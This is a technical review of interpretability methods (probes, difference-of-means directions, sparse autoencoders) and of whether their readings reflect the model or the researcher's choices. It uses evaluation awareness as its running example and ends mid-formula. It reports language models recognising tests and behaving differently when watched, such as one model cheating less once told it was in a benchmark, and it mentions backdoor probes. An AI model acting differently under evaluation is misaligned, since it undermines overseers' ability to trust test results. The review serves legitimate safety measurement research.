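# Identifiability, observer robustness and domain stability: testing whether a decoded representation belongs to the model

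## What a decoded signal is, and what it means to say it belongs to the model

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and computes on them, layer by layer, to produce the next word. Researchers can often predict from these numbers alone whether a statement in the prompt is true, whether the model is about to refuse a request, or whether the prompt looks like a test. Such predictions are common in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs, and AI developers now use them when they assess a model before release.

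Every reading also depends on which examples the researcher labels, which prompts they compare, and which part of the model they look at, so a result may describe the model or mostly reflect those choices. Three ideas help to tell these cases apart. Identifiability means that the available evidence determines a single answer, apart from a stated set of differences that the evidence cannot detect. Observer robustness means that the answer holds under reasonable changes in how the researcher measures. Domain stability means that the signal keeps its meaning and direction when the kind of prompt changes.

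### Activations and decoders

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, usually with some thousands of entries, and that vector is the activation at that layer and token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the main run of activations, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output:

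activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token to another, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, information can remain in an activation after the model no longer uses it.

Nobody assigned a meaning to entry 12 or entry 2,000, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. So the researcher needs a decoder, any procedure that turns activations into a reading. Much of the research uses one of three kinds.

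A linear probe is a small classifier. The researcher gathers activations from labelled examples, say 500 prompts marked "test" and 500 marked "ordinary use", and fits one weight per entry so that the weighted sum is high for the tests and low for the rest. If the property is a quantity, the same method gives a regression. The vector of weights is the probe's direction. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself, or fit noise, and then its success is poor evidence about the model, so researchers have a reason to keep probes this simple.

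A difference of means needs no training. The researcher writes contrast prompts, one set with the property and one without, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is also a direction, but it generally differs from the probe's, even on the same examples. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and prompts with the property average one unit higher on both. The noise in the two entries is independent, and its standard deviation is ten times as large in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), whatever the noise. The best linear probe gives the second entry a hundredth of the first's weight, so its direction is (1, 0.01).

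A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, under the restriction that only a few dictionary entries may be active at once. Each entry is an SAE feature, with its own direction and its own level of activation on every input. The number of features is the width. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the length of the activation as the standard for a model's middle layers. The researcher names a feature only after training, usually from the text that activates it most. Training begins from random values, and the seed is the number that fixes those and the other random choices. (The language model has a seed of its own from its own training; "seed" here means the decoder's.)

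Some newer decoders output sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

### The numbers that decoders produce

A direction is a vector in activation space along which a property supposedly varies. An activation's score is the sum of the products of its entries and the matching entries of the direction. With direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A direction twice as long would double every score, so a score means little on its own.

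Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them, regardless of length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (1, 1) and (1, 0.01) from the toy example have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which is an angle of roughly 45 degrees. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity near 0, so 0.71 would be a strong relation there, though the directions would still be far from identical.

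AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three test prompts, the positive cases, score 5, 3 and 2, and two ordinary prompts score 4 and 1. The test prompt scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.2 is as informative as 0.8, since flipping the direction's sign turns one into the other.

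The usual measure of a decoder's accuracy on quantities is R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the decoder gives 1, 2.5 and 3, the squared errors sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports similar values, from 0.84 to 0.99, for features of position and elapsed time read linearly from the activations of 36 small transformers.

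### The running example: a direction for "this is a test"

Safety evaluators infer how a model will act in use from how it acts in tests. The inference fails if the model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. The rate fell to 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

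Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading its activations, and Anthropic then reported the same behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Researchers are therefore interested in finding a direction in a model's activations that would show evaluation awareness, the literature's term for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

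Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the usual method. The researcher runs the model on one set of prompts framed as a test and another set that look like everyday use, subtracts the mean activation of the second set from that of the first, and checks how well the resulting direction separates new prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs, with phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" on one side and "You are talking to a real user:" on the other. In all six models they examined, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead uses an example pair in which both halves ask whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and only the answer changes, from (A) Yes to (B) No. The directions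 from both constructions are called evaluation awareness, but they may not be the same direction.

Whether a score belongs to the model or to the prompt affects which model an evaluator should examine more closely. Suppose model A gets 0.70 and model B gets 0.80. If the scores belong to the models, B carries the more distinct internal signal, which is a reason to look harder at B's good behaviour in tests. If they belong to the prompts, another wording could put A ahead, and the evaluator would be more suspicious of B only because of how the prompts were worded.

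The same doubt applies to more elaborate instruments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts 43% of audit transcripts at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale of evaluation awareness, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scores come from a judge that grades the findings of an investigator with interpretability tools. The rise of seven percentage points could reflect a change in the model or a difference in how the investigator and judge respond to the two models, and the percentages alone cannot show which.

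### What the observer includes

The observer is the whole measuring set-up: decoder, labels, contrast prompts, layer, token pooling, training data, width and seed. These choices arise for most decoders, except width and seed, which matter mainly for SAEs.

In the toy example, identical prompts gave two directions 45 degrees apart because the decoders differed. Labels also affect a reading because they fix what counts as a positive case. In the collection on which Noël and several earlier groups scored their directions, the "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary" prompts are requests from real users, so a direction that tracks multiple-choice formatting will score well and be mistaken for evaluation awareness. Contrast prompts affect the reading too, since many different texts fit the description "a prompt that announces an evaluation", and Noël could make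 the score appear to rise or fall with model size by changing only the wording.

Whether a signal can be decoded at a given layer can depend on how activations are pooled across tokens. A prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 activations at every layer, and pooling reduces them to one, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last. In Nemotron3-49B, Heidari and colleagues found that the last-token score separated tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but the AUROC then fell to around chance. When they averaged over tokens, the middle layers also separated the two groups. A researcher who checked only the last token in the middle layers would have wrongly concluded that the signal was missing.

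Training data limit what a decoder can distinguish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other does not. An evaluator has the same problem if all the test prompts are formal and all the ordinary prompts are chatty. A decoder trained on these prompts may have learned to detect formality rather than testing, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds would not reveal the mistake.

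Width controls how finely an SAE divides concepts. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a "bank" feature in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. A "test" feature could likewise split into school exams and safety audits. The seed can change which features the SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for one large SAE.

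Even choices that few people would think to write down can change a result. In Noël's project, changing the invisible characters that end each line of a prompt file was enough to reverse the sign of a headline result.

### "Model-native" and "observer-conditioned"

A signal is model-native if it stays the same, up to a stated equivalence, when the observer changes in reasonable ways, and if the model itself uses it. An observer-conditioned measurement is a reading that researchers can reproduce only with a particular observer, so they must report the observer with it. These are working terms, not standard ones. For example, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies "model-native" to all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, including any for which humans have no concept. Its definition does not require a distinction to stay the same when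 the observer changes.

Identifying a signal "up to a stated equivalence" means ignoring differences that carry no information. For example, a direction and the same direction at twice the length rank all prompts identically, so they should count as one finding. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the available interactions. Evidence can single out the class without singling out a member of it, so identifiability is always up to some equivalence.

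The remaining two ideas, reliability and validity, are older and come from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it with other, equally defensible choices, and valid if it measures what it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the classic criterion for validity, that measures of one underlying trait should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they correlate with measures of different traits. For example, two directions for evaluation awareness should agree with each other more than either agrees with a direction for formal English.

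An observer-conditioned reading can be precise and perfectly repeatable. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a sharp transition that was measured to three decimal places and later retracted as a finding about language models, because it came from how the test was built. The same apparatus also detected a real change in a model during training. The two results looked alike and could be told apart only by varying the apparatus.

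Whether a decoded signal belongs to the model or to the observer is a matter of degree. No signal survives every change of observer, so the researcher has to state and defend which changes are reasonable to test. A direction might persist under new seeds and paraphrased prompts but disappear when the pooling rule changes. In that case, listing the changes the signal survived is more informative than assigning it to the model or the observer.

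### Decodable, stable, used

A signal raises three separate questions: whether a decoder can read it from activations, whether the reading stays the same when the observer changes, and whether the model uses the signal to produce its output. A yes to any one of them does not answer the other two.

Good scores on new examples show only that the information can be decoded. Barez and colleagues note that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Joshi and colleagues distinguish decodability, which is an association between activations and a label, from use, which is the effect of an intervention. To estimate that effect, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. One way to do this is steering, which adds the direction to the activation.

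The evidence on the test-awareness direction is mixed. Heidari and colleagues decoded it in all six models, but its score on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model's output showed any recognition of a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. When they steered four of the models with the direction, the outputs showed more such recognition, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The steering results show that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

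The best direction for reading a property may also differ from the best one for changing it. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations across layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies this gap by ranking SAE features in two ways: by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. It then compares the effect of removing the features that rank high on both measures with the effect of removing those that rank high only for the probe.

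A decoded signal is not necessarily unique just because the model uses it. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often when adjusted, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also represent refusal, so a different decoder could find a different direction that works just as well.

The number of these three answers an evaluator needs depends on the job. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that flagged a model's hidden backdoor behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. That may be enough for an alarm, as long as the probe keeps working on the prompts it will be used on. Ranking models by evaluation awareness requires a score that stays stable when the observer changes. To claim that evaluation awareness made a model behave better in a test, an evaluator needs evidence that the model used the decoded signal.

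## Stating the claim and working out whether it can have a unique answer

The claim "the model has an evaluation-awareness direction" is hard to refute. If new contrast prompts give a different direction, a defender can say the two directions capture different aspects of awareness, and if the original direction fails on new prompts, the defender can call those prompts unusual. To make the claim refutable, a researcher has to specify, before looking at the results, the quantity sought, the level at which the result should repeat, and the changes of observer under which it should hold.

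### Writing a claim that can fail

Joshi and colleagues define the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. For the question "how well does this layer separate tests from ordinary use?", the estimand could be the best AUROC that any linear probe could reach over all prompts of the two kinds. Fitting a probe on 1,000 prompts and computing its AUROC on another 200 is one way to estimate that number. The question "how much would the model's behaviour change without this direction?" has a different estimand, and a better probe does not give a better estimate of it.

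A result can repeat at one level and fail at another, so the level of repetition matters. Suppose the first two entries of an activation are always equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5). One decoder reads along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). Their scores match on every prompt, even though the two directions are at right angles. The model's behaviour may still differ when it is steered along each direction. Steering along the first turns (2, 2) into (3, 2), and steering along the second turns it into (2, 3). The model may respond differently to these activations, since neither occurs naturally.

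A researcher can also make the claim about a subspace, such as a plane inside the activation space. Joshi and colleagues point out that projecting an activation onto a plane gives the same result whichever pair of axes one draws in the plane. Evidence about the plane therefore cannot justify labeling one of the axes. Probes trained on different datasets may also return different directions for one concept because each may capture a different part of the same subspace.

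How exact the answer must be depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier only requires knowing the representation up to an affine change, which may stretch, shear, rotate or shift it. Two groups that a flat boundary can separate remain separable this way after such a change. For steering, they suggest that one must know which subspace belongs to the concept, but not the axes within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. A classifier that detects test prompts therefore requires a much less exact answer than the statement "SAE feature 2,117 means 'this is a test'", which is a claim about one coordinate.

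The third item, the changes that the result should survive, has to include changes to the contrast prompts, because a label applies to a feature together with the contrast set that produced it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the honest texts in a contrast set are also the formal ones, so a feature that separates them from the other texts fits the labels "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the feature, the contrast set and the concept together, and trying other contrast sets in which the two concepts don't coincide.

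A claim about evaluation awareness might then read: "Ten independently written sets of contrast prompts each give a difference-of-means direction at layer 20, with activations averaged over tokens. On the same 500 new prompts, the scores from any two of these directions correlate at 0.9 or more." The estimand is the correlation, the level is the score on each input, and the change is the wording of the contrast prompts. Two sets whose scores correlate at 0.6 would refute the claim. The claim does not cover other layers, other ways of pooling or other kinds of prompt.

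### Three rungs of evidence

The estimand also determines what kind of evidence a researcher needs. Joshi and colleagues sort questions by the rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is refusal.

On the first rung, the researcher records which prompts the model refuses and checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. If they do, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

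On the second rung, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. If the rates differ, intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. Another component might have the same effect, so the result does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism. Nor does it show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal).

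Questions on the third rung concern a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? Pearl's three-step method is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the background held fixed. Activation patching, a common technique, copies an activation from one run into another. Joshi and colleagues argue that it performs only the middle step, so they place it on the second rung.

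This last boundary is less sharp for a language model than for a patient in a drug trial, because a researcher can switch off random sampling and rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the patched activation may be one the model would never produce on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn that the effect may then come from the patch itself, either its source or its strength.

Interpretability papers often word their claims at a higher rung than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the claim's wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above the evidence, usually by one rung. A typical two-rung gap is a probing result reported as "the model encodes X".

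The figure is rough because language models did most of the annotation, and their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers excused definite articles and conventional verbs, the share fell to 47%. The study measured what a reader could infer from the wording and did not test whether the findings were correct.

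Even evidence from the right rung may narrow the answer only to an equivalence class of hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable up to such a class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings and weighing them leaves both in the same class, but testing them with a magnet separates them.

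Similarly, a direction that represents being tested and one that represents multiple-choice format stay in the same class until the prompts include either written exams without answer options or pub quizzes with them.

### Agreement across runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if independent training runs produce the same representation, and structurally identifiable if every run recovers a particular hidden truth. Let f and f′ be the representations from two runs, u the hidden truth, h an allowed transformation such as a rotation, and ε a tolerance. The double bars denote the largest distance over all inputs, excluding those with zero probability.

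- Statistical: for any two runs, some h gives ‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε.
- Structural: for every run, some h gives ‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers can test the first condition on real models by training twice and comparing the results, because it contains no hidden variables. The second condition contains u, which nobody can observe in a real language model, so proving it requires an assumption about how u gives rise to the data.

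How closely two models' representations match depends on which transformations are allowed when aligning them. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, trained separately from different seeds. They expressed the mismatch that remained after alignment as a fraction of the size of the representation space. It was 0.219 when they could only reorder the entries and flip signs, 0.150 when they could also rotate, and 0.131 when they could use any linear map. A researcher who asks whether entry 12 means the same thing in both copies will therefore find less agreement than one who asks whether the overall geometry is the same.

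Agreement across runs is necessary for agreement with the truth. If two runs each lie within ε of u after a rotation, they lie within 2ε of each other after a rotation, by the triangle inequality. The contrapositive gives a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. If the best alignment of two runs leaves a distance of 0.3, then for any proposed truth, at least one run is 0.15 or more away from it. The definitions assume perfect training on unlimited data, so two real runs may differ either because the answer is ambiguous or because training stopped short of the best solution.

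Agreement between runs is not sufficient, because they can all make the same mistake. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Three concepts have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model stores them in an activation with two entries. The first entry is the first concept's strength, and the second is the second concept's strength minus the third's, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that is optimal for this arrangement outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It misses the third concept and ranks the first highest, although the second is the strongest.

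From these readings the SAE rebuilds (0.5, 0.2) exactly, so its training does not push it to change. The activation cannot show which strengths are the true ones, because 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0. If SAEs trained from a hundred different seeds all gave 0.2 and 0, their agreement would come from the method. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal SAE is unique and correct when the true features are extremely sparse, meaning that two or more are almost never active at once.

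Another shared distortion comes from the objective that SAEs are trained on. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that, for an idealised version of this objective, no optimal feature is active only when a particular other feature is active. This rules out hierarchies such as a general feature for tests and a narrower one for safety audits, because the narrower feature would be active only when the general one was. The objective could therefore cause SAEs from every seed to lack the general feature, even if the model used it.

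### What reconstruction leaves open

The size of the ambiguity can be worked out exactly for linear dictionaries. An SAE approximates an activation x by a sum of dictionary directions, also called atoms:

x ≈ Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the atoms, and the code z lists how strongly each one is active. Now take any invertible matrix R and replace D by DR and z by R⁻¹z. The product does not change:

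(DR)(R⁻¹z) = Dz

The two dictionaries rebuild the same activation, so reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about autoencoders in general. If one solution has separate coordinates for speech and music, an equally good solution has coordinates that mix the two.

A dictionary with the atoms e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1) gives the activation (3, 1) the code (3, 1). Rotating the atoms by 45 degrees gives (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps their length at 1. In the new dictionary, the same activation has the code (4/√2, 2/√2), or about (2.83, 1.41). Each code rebuilds the activation perfectly with its own dictionary. If a researcher had labelled e1 "exam" and e2 "formal English", each rotated atom would mix the two.

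Sparsity removes much of this freedom. Suppose the activations all lie on the two axes, at points such as (3, 0) and (0, 2). The original dictionary needs one active atom for each point, but the rotated dictionary needs two, since (3, 0) becomes about (2.12, 2.12). A limit of one active atom per input therefore rules out the rotated dictionary. The only changes still allowed are reordering the atoms, flipping their signs and rescaling them, all of which are harmless, and fixing every atom's length at 1 rules out rescaling too. SAEs rely on this effect, but it depends on the data. If most activations looked like (3, 1), with both atoms active, a limit of two would not distinguish the dictionaries.

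### One dictionary, several codes

Even if two training runs of an SAE find the same atoms, the decoded representation may not be unique. A dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has entries, so the same activation can have several codes.

Suppose a dictionary contains all four atoms from the example: e1, e2, (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2, and each input can have two active atoms. The activation (3, 1) then has six exact codes, one for each pair of atoms, and four of them use no negative strengths. One code has strengths 3 and 1 on the first pair of atoms, and another has strengths of about 2.83 and 1.41 on the second pair. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore represent the activation with no active features in common. A penalty on the total strength would select one of the codes, but the choice would again come from the method.

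In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove an impossibility theorem showing that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For any limit k of at least two active atoms, and enough atoms in total, they construct a dictionary that contains k axes plus two extra atoms in the plane of the last two axes. The extra pair spans the same plane, so anything written with those two axes can be rewritten with the pair. If the inputs make use of this plane, then for every continuous encoder that uses the dictionary, another encoder reconstructs the activations equally well and obeys the same limit but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem does not establish how often trained SAEs contain such planes.

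The classical remedy is the restricted isometry condition, which requires a sparse code and the activation it rebuilds to have nearly the same length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here δ is a number below 1, and the condition must hold for every code with up to 2k active atoms. Suppose z and z′ each use at most k atoms and rebuild the same activation. Their difference uses at most 2k atoms, and D(z − z′) = 0. The left side of the condition, (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖², is then at most 0, so z and z′ must be equal. An activation therefore has at most one code that uses k or fewer atoms. The four-atom dictionary fails the condition because the difference between its two codes is (3, 1, −2.83, −1.41), with squared length 9 + 1 + 8 + 2 = 20, but the dictionary maps it to zero.

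Nobody can check the condition in full for a realistic SAE, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active features from a dictionary of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets of features that are active on actual pairs of inputs. They prove that if two SAEs meet this weaker condition and reconstruct activations accurately, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the SAEs' dictionaries and codes nearly match, up to order and sign. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and corrected it.

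The theorem does not cover the SAEs in use. With 40 active features and activations scaled to length 1, its bound requires every reconstruction error to be below about 0.01. Nelson and colleagues measured average squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18 on Pythia-160M, so the errors were roughly 0.4. The theorem is better read as a guide to what makes codes more stable than as a guarantee.

They tested that guide by training SAEs with identical settings and different seeds, then matching the atoms of each pair of dictionaries. The dictionary score below is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms. The code score is the number of features active in both SAEs on the same input, divided by the number active in at least one. The standard SAE, in the first row, keeps the largest positive strengths. Each later row adds one change to the row above. The second allows negative strengths, the third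 penalises violations of the restricted isometry condition, and the fourth replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The synthetic data came from a known random dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

| SAE | Synthetic data: dictionary | Synthetic data: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
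| + isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the language model, the standard SAE's dictionaries look fairly similar, with a score of 0.813, but the code overlap is 0.398. At that overlap, only about 23 of the 40 features active on a typical input have an active match in the other SAE. A researcher who compared only the dictionaries would overestimate how much two observers agree about a particular prompt.

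The five-step encoder solves the problem almost completely on synthetic data, but on Pythia-160M it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four and the least consistent codes. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the reading is unique. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may not be built from a sparse dictionary, in which case no exact solution exists.

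Nelson and colleagues also took the trained dictionaries and searched for a good code separately for each input, instead of using the SAE's encoder. For the SAE with negative strengths on the simpler synthetic data, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good but the encoder used them poorly. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. The trained encoders there agreed more than the dictionaries alone would suggest, and part of that agreement may come from the encoders' shared design. Because the search method is approximate, the drop is a reason to suspect this effect but doesn't measure its size.

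### When every explanation passes the test

This ambiguity also arises outside SAEs, and evidence from interventions does not remove it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used a network small enough to list its possible explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The researchers asked which algorithm the network used and which parts of the network carried it out.

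They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite order, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. They tested each match by intervention, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still matched. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different mappings. So even a perfect score on second-rung evidence did not determine which algorithm the network was running.

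The totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations. A researcher interested only in the algorithm would merge many of these, but more than one would remain because two different algorithms passed. The XOR task is also weak evidence because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, and many explanations can fit four cases.

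When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, though it stopped falling at about four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. None of these networks is a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink at scale, but they ask anyone who expects this to show why it would.

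Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to identify a unique one. A more promising approach is to gather data in which the competing explanations differ. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if they vary separately across the pairs, but if two concepts such as sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers a mixture of them. The guarantee therefore depends on the variety in the pairs, which a researcher can at least inspect.

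### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many researchers would say that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe this view: an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model does or lets people control it. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda and colleagues similarly proposed judging interpretability by success on tasks chosen for their relevance to an ultimate goal.

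The precedent is weak because the two versions of mechanics agree on every experiment, so choosing between them makes no difference to any prediction. Two decoders usually agree only on the prompts that someone has tried. For example, one direction might respond to testing and another to multiple-choice format. Both could score an AUROC of 0.95 on a dataset where testing and multiple-choice format always occur together, but the directions would disagree on the first realistic test without answer options. This is the core of Joshi and colleagues' objection that success on a practice task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail on the real one.

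The practical view is still right for some purposes. For example, an evaluator who wants an alarm for one known kind of prompt, and has tested it on that kind, can ignore the other directions that would have worked. Stronger claims need uniqueness. Without it, removing one direction does not show that the information is gone, because another direction may carry it, and finding no signal with one decoder does not show that the signal is absent. Steering vectors have the same ambiguity, so a vector that changes the model's behaviour need not be the one the model uses.

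An evaluator who gives up on uniqueness will have the most trouble comparing models. If two sets of contrast prompts separate tests from ordinary use equally well but rank the models in opposite orders, the evaluator has no grounds for preferring either ranking. The question of which model is more aware of being tested then has no answer until the evaluator specifies the contrast prompts or finds evidence against one of the sets.

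## Measuring what can be predicted without the model

Suppose every test prompt in a dataset ends with "Answer A, B, C or D" and no ordinary prompt does. A probe, a difference of means, or an SAE feature that responds to answer options will separate the two groups. Retraining these decoders with new seeds or widths will change little, because they can all detect the same phrase. The signal would pass repeated stability tests even if the model only stored the prompt and made no other use of it. This is a realistic concern for evaluation awareness, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that the probes respond mostly to the format of benchmarks.

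A researcher should first measure a floor, the score that can be reached from simple inputs without the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if its accuracy beats both the share of the most common label and the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. Researchers also use other floors to guard against other ways of getting a good score.

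### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit noise. To check for this, the researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and scores it on new examples, where it should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the procedure is at fault. Perhaps the researcher tried many layers and reported the one that happened to score best on the test examples. (A direction built from contrast prompts also needs a floor of its own, the score of a direction built from prompts with no relevant content.)

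*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to decode ten emotions from a model's activations. The probe reached 63.6% accuracy, 53 points above the same probe with shuffled labels (10.6%), which was close to guessing (10.0%). A classifier that saw only word statistics reached 54.6%, so the activations added nine points to what could be predicted from the text.

Control tasks are a harder version of the same check. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can do well on such a task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Memorising is useless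 on new examples when labels are shuffled in the ordinary way, but it works here because the same words return in the test sentences.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check.

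Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. A probe therefore memorises better when words are easier to recognise from the activations.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of holding the probe back. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. On this view there is no difference between a probe that reads a property and one that learns it, and researchers should use the best probe they can find. The useful comparison is with a stated, simpler input:

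gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

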